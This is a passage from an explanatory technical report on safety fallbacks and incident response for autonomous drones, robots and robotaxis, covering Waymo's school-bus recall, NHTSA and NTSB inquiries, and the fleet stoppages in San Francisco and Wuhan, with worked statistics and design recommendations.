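This filter depends on an accurate height measurement. If the sensor reads 15 metres when the drone is at 5, the filter permits 10 metres per second, and the drone hits the ground before it can begin to brake. The Pendleton error was in the opposite direction. The lidar read near zero while the drone was high in the air, and a monitor using the same lidar would also have registered the drone as landed.

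A barometer would have shown that the drone was still in the air. Air pressure near the ground falls by about 12 pascals per metre, so at 66 metres it is almost 800 pascals lower than at the pad. Cheap barometers drift too much to distinguish a landing from a hover at half a metre, but they can easily detect a difference that large. The drone could also reduce thrust slightly and measure whether it starts to sink, which it would not do if it had landed.

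A second network provides only weak evidence for checking a learned policy if it uses the same camera or was trained on the same data. Monitors that read the policy's internal state also depend on its inputs, so they are a poor defence against a faulty sensor. For a robot arm, a force sensor in the wrist or a light curtain that detects a person entering the work area could provide independent evidence.

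### Fallbacks for walking and handling objects

A walking robot in mid-stride may have no safe way to stand still, whereas drones can often hover and cars can usually brake, which gives engineers a simple manoeuvre to verify. In a standard simplified model, a robot moving forward at 1 metre per second, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres high and directly above its foot, must put its next foot 0.30 metres ahead to come to rest. If it waits t seconds, that distance grows by a factor of e^(t/0.30). After 0.13 seconds, the length of one action chunk from the GR00T N1 model described earlier, it is 0.47 metres. After 0.3 seconds it is about 0.8 metres, which may be farther than the robot can step. The fallback must therefore act quickly, and there must be a clear place for the foot.

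For robots that handle objects, freezing the arm is sensible if the gripper is empty but may be harmful if the arm is pressing against someone or tilting a pan of hot oil. Opening the gripper could be worse. A verified controller would need to account for friction, the object's weight and whatever the object is touching, and the robot often measures none of these accurately.

Some researchers therefore learn the safety filter from data as well. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a network on data that included failures to predict how a scene changes with the robot's actions. They then approximated which predicted states would lead to failure and overrode actions heading there. On a real robot arm, the filter helped prevent the contents of a bag from spilling, a hazard that is very hard to define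 with hand-written equations. But a learned filter gives up much of the original safety argument, because its predictions may be wrong in scenes unlike the training data, which is also where the policy is most likely to need help.

### When the switch itself does harm

A fallback has to work in difficult surroundings. On 21 February 2025 Amazon tested the MK30's emergency landing at Pendleton by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above it. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). In November 2025 the emergency landing worked in Waco, Texas, after an MK30 clipped an internet cable and damaged its propellers.

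The system for taking control of a drone can also be faulty. CHIRP, a British aviation safety programme, describes a drone that crashed near a hospital in Coventry while flying with a second, "safety" pilot. That pilot's hand controller had been in the "disarm" position since take-off. When the drone came within the controller's range, this setting and a software bug together cut power to the motors.

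False alarms expose drones to such risks more often. Suppose a policy would crash a drone once in 100,000 flight hours, and a monitor catches every such case but also triggers a needless emergency landing once in 1,000 hours. The drone then makes 100 needless emergency landings for each necessary one. If 2% of emergency landings end in a crash, the system causes about two crashes for each one it prevents. To reduce crashes overall, emergency landings have to fail less than about 1% of the time, or the monitor has to raise fewer false alarms. Across a fleet, false alarms may also happen at the same time, because a dust cloud that triggers one on one drone can do the same on every nearby drone with the same monitor.

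## Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026: a fix under investigation

In autumn 2025, a fault in Waymo's driverless taxis made them slow or stop for a school bus that was letting children on or off, then illegally drive past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Each event lasted only seconds and damaged nothing, so the fault took weeks to recognize, whereas the drone crashes in Pendleton were obvious immediately. Waymo had installed a repair on every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked.

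### How new predictions triggered an older rule

Waymo described the sequence of events in recall report 25E084, submitted on 10 December 2025. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and Waymo installed it widely in mid-September. The earliest event that Waymo later traced to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such events, identified the behaviour and wrote a repair. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release the repair as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after every car had received the repair.

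The new prediction method caused the fault only in combination with an older feature, which is designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Earlier releases had this feature without the fault. After the August release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

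An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a car chooses between staying and moving by comparing penalties. The penalty for staying is 10 points multiplied by the predicted probability that the bus is about to set off, and the penalty for passing a stopped bus is 3 points. If the old method puts the probability at 0.1, the penalty for staying is 1 point and the car waits. If the new method puts it at 0.5, the penalty for staying is 5 points and the car passes the bus, although nobody has changed the rule. Waymo has not published how its cars make this choice.

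The new predictions may have been accurate. A bus loading children usually does leave soon, so a method that predicts this correctly would trigger the older rule more often.

Waymo's fix stopped the cars from putting the priority-vehicle rule ahead of waiting for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In the example, the car would rule out the move whatever the probability. Waymo did not report reversing the change to the prediction method.

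Tests of the prediction method alone could easily have missed the fault. To catch it, engineers would have had to run the whole driving system on school-bus encounters and check that the car stayed still. A warehouse robot with a rule to clear the way for forklifts needs the same kind of test. If a new model recognizes an approaching forklift earlier, the robot may start to pull away while a worker is still loading the robot.

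It is unclear how much a learned component was involved. Waymo left the report's cause field blank and did not say whether it had retrained a network or engineers had written the priority-vehicle rule by hand.

### What each observer noticed

Waymo detected the event of 22 September through its own fleet monitoring, although the car received no citation. But Waymo only later recognized it as the first case. The higher rate of passes, which takes many events to establish, led to the repair.

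Waymo knew of 12 related police citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. A citation establishes that a car passed a school bus, but not why.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The car had stopped beside a school bus, then driven around the front of it near children who were getting off. This may be the same event as Waymo's first case, since both took place on 22 September, but Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA described one that stopped. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

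The Austin school district (Austin ISD) had the most direct view, because its buses carry cameras. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The bus cameras also provided a check that did not depend on Waymo's software. A car that fails to recognize a school bus may not record the encounter, but the bus's cameras still film it. Operators of other robots can often find similar outside evidence, such as warehouse security footage or workers' complaints.

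But the district could not see which software each car was running. Its main complaint was that five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Installation had only begun that day and took until 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the five passes do not prove that the repair failed. To settle such questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident.

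The district's 19 passes and Waymo's 12 citations are consistent, because police do not cite every pass and Waymo counted only citations it had linked to this fault. The district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. That is several weeks before Waymo had widely installed the new release, so the district's total may include passes with another cause.

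### Why repair instead of rolling back?

The hotfix was a forward fix. A rollback seems possible in theory, because Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo has not explained its choice, but several reasons are plausible.

By 30 October the engineers had written the fix. A rollback would also have needed testing and a staged installation, so it might have saved little time. It would have removed every other improvement since August, some of which may have prevented collisions. Waymo may also have since made map changes or added cars that depended on the newer software.

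Rollback would have been more useful earlier, because an operator can roll back before understanding the fault. If Waymo had compared the two releases in the first days of October and found more passes with the new one, it could have returned to the old one while its engineers searched for the cause. Instead, Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and took another 18 days to repair the last car. Whether an earlier comparison was feasible depends on how quickly the passes accumulated, which Waymo has not published.

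If Waymo's engineers can switch off a single rule remotely, they could also have disabled the priority-vehicle rule for school buses and kept the rest of the release. They would have needed to know which rule was responsible, which they did at some point in October. A fleet whose behaviour comes from a single large network would not have this option, because it has no separate rule to switch off.

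NHTSA asked Waymo whether and when it had withdrawn the unmodified system, and whether the modified part could be replaced with earlier versions.

### Incidents after the repair

When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district disagreed, and its police chief cited another pass on 1 December as evidence that the November changes had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

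The best-documented later case had a different cause from the recalled fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

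The software repair may have worked as intended in this case, since the car did stop and wait, but the result was the same for the children at the bus stop. To verify a repair, an operator should therefore count every repetition of the dangerous behaviour before sorting the events by cause. If it counts only events with the original cause, it can declare success while the hazard continues.

The car acted on a mistaken "no" and drove past a loading bus, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have caused a short wait. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "no" when the car's sensors detect what may be flashing lights.

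On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) summarizes the agency's opening document. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo completed the repair. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

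The query does not establish that the repair failed. The document does not give the causes of the later incidents, and NHTSA treats the total number as confidential. It lists eight citations from Austin, far fewer than the 19 passes that Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports for the district, and nobody has explained the difference. Waymo's reply does not settle the matter either, because a car can pass a bus without being cited and schools were closed for much of the period since March.

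### Testing whether a rare fault has become rarer

Suppose a fleet illegally passes 12 buses before a repair and 6 after it, and meets the same number of stopped buses in both periods. The rate has halved, but this could be luck. If the repair changed nothing, each of the 18 events had an independent 50% chance of falling after it. The probability that 6 or fewer did is the sum of C(18, k)/2¹⁸ for k from 0 to 6, where C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 18. This is 31,180/262,144, or about 0.12.

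This is the one-sided p-value, meaning that a repair with no effect would produce a result at least this good about one time in eight. To get below the customary 0.05, the operator would need to see no more than 4 events after the repair.

The calculation depends heavily on exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail. If the fleet meets r times as many stopped buses after the repair as before, a useless repair would leave each event with a probability of r/(1 + r) of falling in the later period. The same 12 and 6 events then lead to very different conclusions:

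| Stopped buses met after the repair | Change in passes per stopped bus | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many as before | None | 0.61 |
| The same number | Down by half | 0.12 |
| Three times as many | Down by five-sixths | 0.0002 |

Miles are a poor measure of exposure here because a car can only make this error when it meets a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars keep driving at night, at weekends and through the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so passes per mile would be far lower in June than in September even if the software had not changed. NHTSA therefore asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For a robot arm that sometimes drops glasses, the equivalent measure would be the number of glasses it has picked up rather than the hours it has worked.

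NHTSA's statement about "most" incidents has the same difficulty. Schools were in session for about 9 weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025 and, allowing for holidays, about 35 weeks from then until the query opened. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters. These figures assume that NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026. If its count ended in January, the two periods would be of similar length, and a majority after the repair would suggest little or no improvement. The calculation would also need to account for growth in the fleet.

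Waiting for more incidents is a slow and unpleasant way to find out whether a repair worked. For an 80% chance of confirming that a rate has halved, an operator needs roughly 40 events before the repair and would then see about 20 after it. Confirming a larger drop also takes many encounters. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters, the operator would need about 30,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that the new software fails less than a tenth as often, by the same arithmetic as for Tesla's test group.

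A faster test is to replay recorded encounters, including every known failure and many ordinary stops, through both the old and new software. Replay works well for school buses because the correct action is to stay still, and the recording remains realistic as long as the car does so. However, replay would not have caught the January 2026 mistake unless the test included the remote agent.

A staged rollout can provide a fair comparison on the road. Between 5 and 17 November, some cars had the hotfix and others did not, in the same cities and on the same school days. If Waymo chose the first cars at random, it could compare passes per encounter between the two groups without holidays skewing the result. But twelve days is a short time to measure a rare fault, and keeping half the fleet on software known to pass school buses would be hard to justify.

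### The recalls and their vehicle counts

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 include the following six. The oldest appears in a notice from NHTSA (2025), and the numbers for the last two come from Rivers.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (25E034) | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Complete by 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 (25E084) | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed 5–17 November 2025 |
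| May 2026 (26E026) | Driving onto flooded, faster roads | 3,791 | In development when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 (26E035) | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Installed 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 (26E086) | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development at the end of November |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Complete before Waymo filed |

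Three of these repairs were complete before Waymo filed the recall. When a company owns its cars and updates them over the network, a recall is often a public record of a repair already made.

Some published counts conflict. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. The June recall covered the same number, so the report probably repeated the older figure. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the closed-lane recall at over 4,400, which agrees with Rivers. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) says the school-bus query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own cars. That share may also be based on the older figure, since the query's 2,895 vehicles are 75% of 3,871 but only 65% of 4,488.

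The query also covers 172 fewer vehicles than the school-bus recall. Waymo may have retired some of the older cars, but neither the company nor NHTSA has explained the difference.

### Restricting the fleet while there is no repair

Waymo's response to flooding was much faster than its response to school buses. In April 2026, a Waymo car that came to a flooded road detected the water but only slowed down, according to the company, which restricted its fleet the same day. It could do this before fixing the software because weather forecasts and maps show in advance where flooding is likely.

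School buses are also fairly predictable, since they run on school days along planned routes. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district's police chief said Waymo "respectfully declined" (WSMV, 2025, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*). On 24 November 2025, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked in an email whether the company had stopped or would stop operating at those times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

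The request would have halted Waymo's service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and by then Waymo believed it had fixed the fault. It could have considered a narrower restriction, such as keeping cars away from the district's bus stops for a few minutes around each scheduled pickup. This would have been most useful in October, when Waymo knew of the behaviour but had not yet deployed a fix. Its recall report mentions no restriction during that time.

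Waymo restricted freeway driving in spring 2026 but lifted the first restriction too soon. After the April incidents in Phoenix, the company limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Bay Area incidents followed in May. Better information about closures was a reasonable response to the Phoenix incidents because those construction zones had been planned in advance. It was not enough in the Bay Area, where the software sometimes wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone. The software had made a similar error in priorities with the school buses.

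On 19 May the company restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software. An operator can safely resume driving before the whole fleet is updated if only updated cars return, but it then needs a reliable record of each car's version.

A restriction works best when the machine can reliably detect the forbidden situation. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce with a map, but a ban on closed lanes relies on the same recognition of cones and signs that has failed. Similarly, if a warehouse robot misjudges glass doors, closing off the aisles that have them is safer than telling it to avoid glass.

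### California's freeway ban

The freeway problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins, citing the recall record, reports that after eight closed-lane incidents Waymo made a change on 6 November 2026 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three more incidents followed on 9 November. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic.

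California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record, the department cited three times the cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and the attempt to pass the police. Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide and filed its two recalls on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

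The three incidents on 9 November suggest that the change of 6 November failed to contain the fault. There had been eight incidents in 37 days, so without any change Waymo would have expected about 0.65 in the next three days. If the incidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 3%. But cars with the same software may fail at the same lane closure for the same reason, so three incidents in one day may be little more evidence than one. Even one would show that the cars could still enter closed lanes.

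## San Francisco and Wuhan: robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Driverless taxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in the Chinese city of Wuhan three months later. Unlike Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in 2026, these stops were not the operators' decision, and the operators struggled to get the cars moving again. Nobody has traced either event to a bad driving policy. The trouble came from the cars' dependence on people and computers elsewhere.

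### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time, and some waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

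City officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead describes more than 1,500 stalled cars. The figures more likely count stoppages than cars, because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later.

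At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In at least one case, emergency staff who phoned the company waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

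### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, Wuhan police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Police said nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

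*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) describes one rider, Lu Guanggu, who spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Lu's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer. The doors worked, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

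Another rider pressed the emergency button several times, but the system disconnected each call. That rider needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. The button worked for a third rider, who got an answer within seconds and walked away. These mixed results would fit an overloaded call centre as well as a broken connection.

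### What is known about the cause in Wuhan

The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars' software, Baidu's servers or the network between them. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. Baidu had still not disclosed a cause or a repair by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's return. Neither the city nor the company appears to have published a cause since.

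The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days after the event, presents this as fact but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang Zhen that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. Riders also heard from the car or customer service that there was a network problem.

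This is plausible but unproven. An onboard fault shared by all the cars, such as a security certificate that expires on each of them in the same minute, could also stop cars across a city. Caixin puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so a complete loss of the cloud might have stopped far more than 100, unless most cars were parked or the count of stopped cars was incomplete.

The right repair depends on where the fault was. If the servers failed, rolling back the cars' software would not have helped, but Baidu might have been able to undo a recent change to the servers. If the fault was in the cars, rolling back their software might have worked, provided they could still receive the rollback.

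### Why a safe stop can become dangerous

A driverless car reaches a minimal risk condition by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. It stops in the safest place it can still reach, such as a parking bay, the shoulder or, failing those, its own lane, then turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. The risk is minimal only relative to the car's remaining options, so a stop in a fast lane can count as a minimal risk condition.

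Under SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, wants the standard to set a lower limit on what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, is arguably closer to Level 3. That describes the San Francisco cars fairly well, since Waymo says they were waiting for answers. A car in that position needs a time limit, after which it moves somewhere safer without an answer.

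A stationary taxi is dangerous on a fast road because drivers may see it too late to stop. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour needs about 74 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stationary taxi 50 metres ahead, the driver hits it at about 62 kilometres per hour.

A single stopped car is a tolerable risk if help comes quickly, but when many cars stop together, help comes late for most of them. Suppose a city has ten recovery crews and each needs ten minutes to clear a car. One stopped car blocks its lane for ten minutes. If 100 cars stop together, the crews clear ten every ten minutes, so the average car waits 55 minutes and the total is 5,500 car-minutes. That is 550 times as much exposure to a collision from 100 times as many cars. These figures are invented and leave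 out the traffic jam, which would delay the crews but also slow the cars that might hit something.

Stopped cars can also trap each other. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. An assistance system that handles each car separately would not find that order.

### How a queue of requests grows

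Remote assistance can fail even when every assistant is working normally. In this example, also with invented figures, 40 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can clear 80 requests a minute. They keep up if 75 arrive each minute, but if 100 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait 7.5 minutes. Even if arrivals then drop to 40 a minute, the assistants need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

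A real queue would probably grow faster, because a waiting car holds up others that then ask for help as well.

A modest cut in requests has a large effect near this limit. If the cars in the example sent a quarter fewer requests, 75 would arrive each minute instead of 100, and the queue would not build up. Waymo chose to reduce its confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This removes a human check at junctions that are more confusing than usual, and Waymo's post gives no evidence that the cars cross as safely without it. The check was not wholly reliable either, as the remote agent's wrong answer about the Austin school bus showed a few weeks later.

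Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a form of triage for operational problems. Suppose 5 of the 100 requests a minute are urgent, for example because the car is blocking an ambulance. With 40 assistants, one becomes free every 0.75 seconds on average, so urgent requests moved to the front of the queue wait about a second instead of 7.5 minutes, while the wait for other requests rises only to 8 minutes.

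A staff shortage alone may not explain the delays. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) lists about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At 30 seconds per request, 70 people could clear 140 a minute. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request within two hours, the average would have been only 58 a minute. So the requests must have come in short bursts or taken much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer assistants were available, or the stalled cars generated many requests of their own. Smith suggested that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone, and that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

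### Restrictions, a partial return and a new standard

Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the blackout and resumed it the next day, while Baidu's suspension in Wuhan lasted four months. Baidu's customer service told Wang Zhen that operations had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that the service was closed throughout the city.

The Chinese authorities also acted nationally, halting new robotaxi licences and barring companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). This kept the risk from growing while companies reviewed their systems, but it left existing fleets in place. The authorities had lifted the suspension by 23 July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

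In early August, people in three Wuhan districts found they could order Apollo Go cars again. FintecDaily describes a limited return on simpler suburban roads, away from the busiest districts, and in one area users waited a long time without getting a car. Returning to quiet roads first is sensible because a stopped car does less harm there, but it doesn't make another stoppage less likely. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot judge whether Baidu has reduced that risk. On 18 August Baidu updated the service's terms, which list network failures, lost communication and hacking among the risks a rider accepts.

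China has also issued its first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026. The Wuhan stoppage did not prompt the standard as a whole, since the government had already published a draft in February. The government issued the final version on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The June draft gave models that already have approval until 1 August 2028 to comply, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

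According to 凤凰网's hundred-day article, that draft required the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car waiting for a remote answer, as Waymo's did, would eventually have to take some safe action itself. The effect on a case like Wuhan depends on what counts as "reasonable". If the cars there did lose their connection, they already acted on their own by stopping, so the rule would help only if it prohibits stopping in a fast lane when the car could still drive to an exit.

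The final version of the standard sets out when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out, according to the ministry's explanation as relayed in 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026). A short TechNode notice confirms that the standard covers remote assistance. Neither account mentions whether stopping in a live lane is acceptable.

Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles are more concrete. They require the operator to send staff to an immobilized driverless car within 15 minutes and to have at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Waymo had far fewer remote assistants per car worldwide, but they only advise the cars, so the jobs are not the same.

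### Who may order a fleet to stop

During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo may have withdrawn them because of that call rather than on its own initiative, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025). Phoning an executive is a poor emergency procedure because it works only for people who have the number.

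California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials declare an area closed to driverless vehicles. A company with cars there then has two minutes to direct them to leave, and it must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in the area can remain there much longer.

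The department itself may limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. In China, a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would let authorities order makers to suspend a driving system that poses a safety risk. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a machine-written database entry, attributes the draft to the Wuhan stoppage, although the police ministry had already proposed revising the law in 2021.

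Inside the company, the authority required to give an order should depend on how much harm the order could do if it were a mistake. Any duty manager should be able to stop new trips at once, because a mistake would only lose some business. An order for every car to stop where it is could repeat what happened in Wuhan, so it should need a second person's approval unless the danger is immediate.

### Choosing the kind of stop

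An operator therefore needs several commands, which it has defined and tested before an emergency:

| Command | When it is useful | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Take no new trips | A rare fault, or early doubts about an update | Cars with riders keep driving |
| Finish the trip, then park | A widespread power cut | Depots and parking places fill up |
| Leave or avoid an area | A fire, flood or road closure | Cars crowd the exits |
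| Pull over at the next safe place | A fault that makes further driving risky | Riders may have to get out far from help |
| Stop immediately | Driving even a few more metres would be worse | Cars block fast lanes and each other |

In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots "in waves". Waves keep the line at the depot short. If 200 cars drive at once to a depot that can admit five a minute, the last one waits 40 minutes and the line outside may block the street. If the operator releases 25 cars every five minutes, the line never exceeds about 25 cars, and the others stay parked out of the way. Operators should restart a fleet in waves too, since hundreds of cars reconnecting at once may overload the servers again.

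### Machines that the command cannot reach

A car that has lost its connection can't receive commands over the network. One solution is for every car to stop if it goes too long without a regular signal from the operator. This prevents a disconnected car from driving indefinitely with a known fault, but it also allows one failed server to stop the whole fleet, which is what happened in Wuhan if the usual explanation is correct.

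A gradual response would avoid much of that danger. After 30 seconds without a signal, a car could refuse new trips but continue its current one. After a few minutes, it could head for a stopping place stored in its map. It would stop in its lane only if its sensors or driving computer had also failed. At 40 kilometres per hour, a car covers two kilometres in three minutes, which is often enough to leave an elevated road. The operator should assign different stopping places to different cars, or a hundred of them may arrive at the same lay-by.

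But a car with a dangerous driving fault would also keep going for those few minutes. An operator that already suspects such a fault can shorten the limit while it still has contact with the car. Operators also have to decide when a slow connection counts as a lost one. Companies' answers to a US senator showed that their network delays varied and suggested that each company sets its own safety threshold, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

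Every car should confirm that it has received a stop command and reached a safe place. The operator can then send crews to the last known positions of the cars that have not replied. Some of Waymo's remote staff in the US can prompt a stopped car to creep out of its lane at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This means they did not use this option during the blackout, when people had to fetch dozens of cars by hand. Emergency crews need a way to move a car without the network, and California requires companies to give them access to a manual override.

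Operators can rehearse for fleet-wide stoppages. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, and a co-author have proposed that robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A useful exercise would cut the connection to a hundred simulated cars at rush hour and record where each one stops.

The same test is worth running on other fleets, with different measures of success. Warehouse robots that all freeze may block the fire exits. Delivery drones cannot wait long for a reply, and if they all return to one pad, they need a set order for landing. A robot whose policy runs in the cloud needs an on-board fallback controller that can at least put down the load and move the robot out of the way.

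## Cruise, October 2023: reconstructing a crash and reporting it

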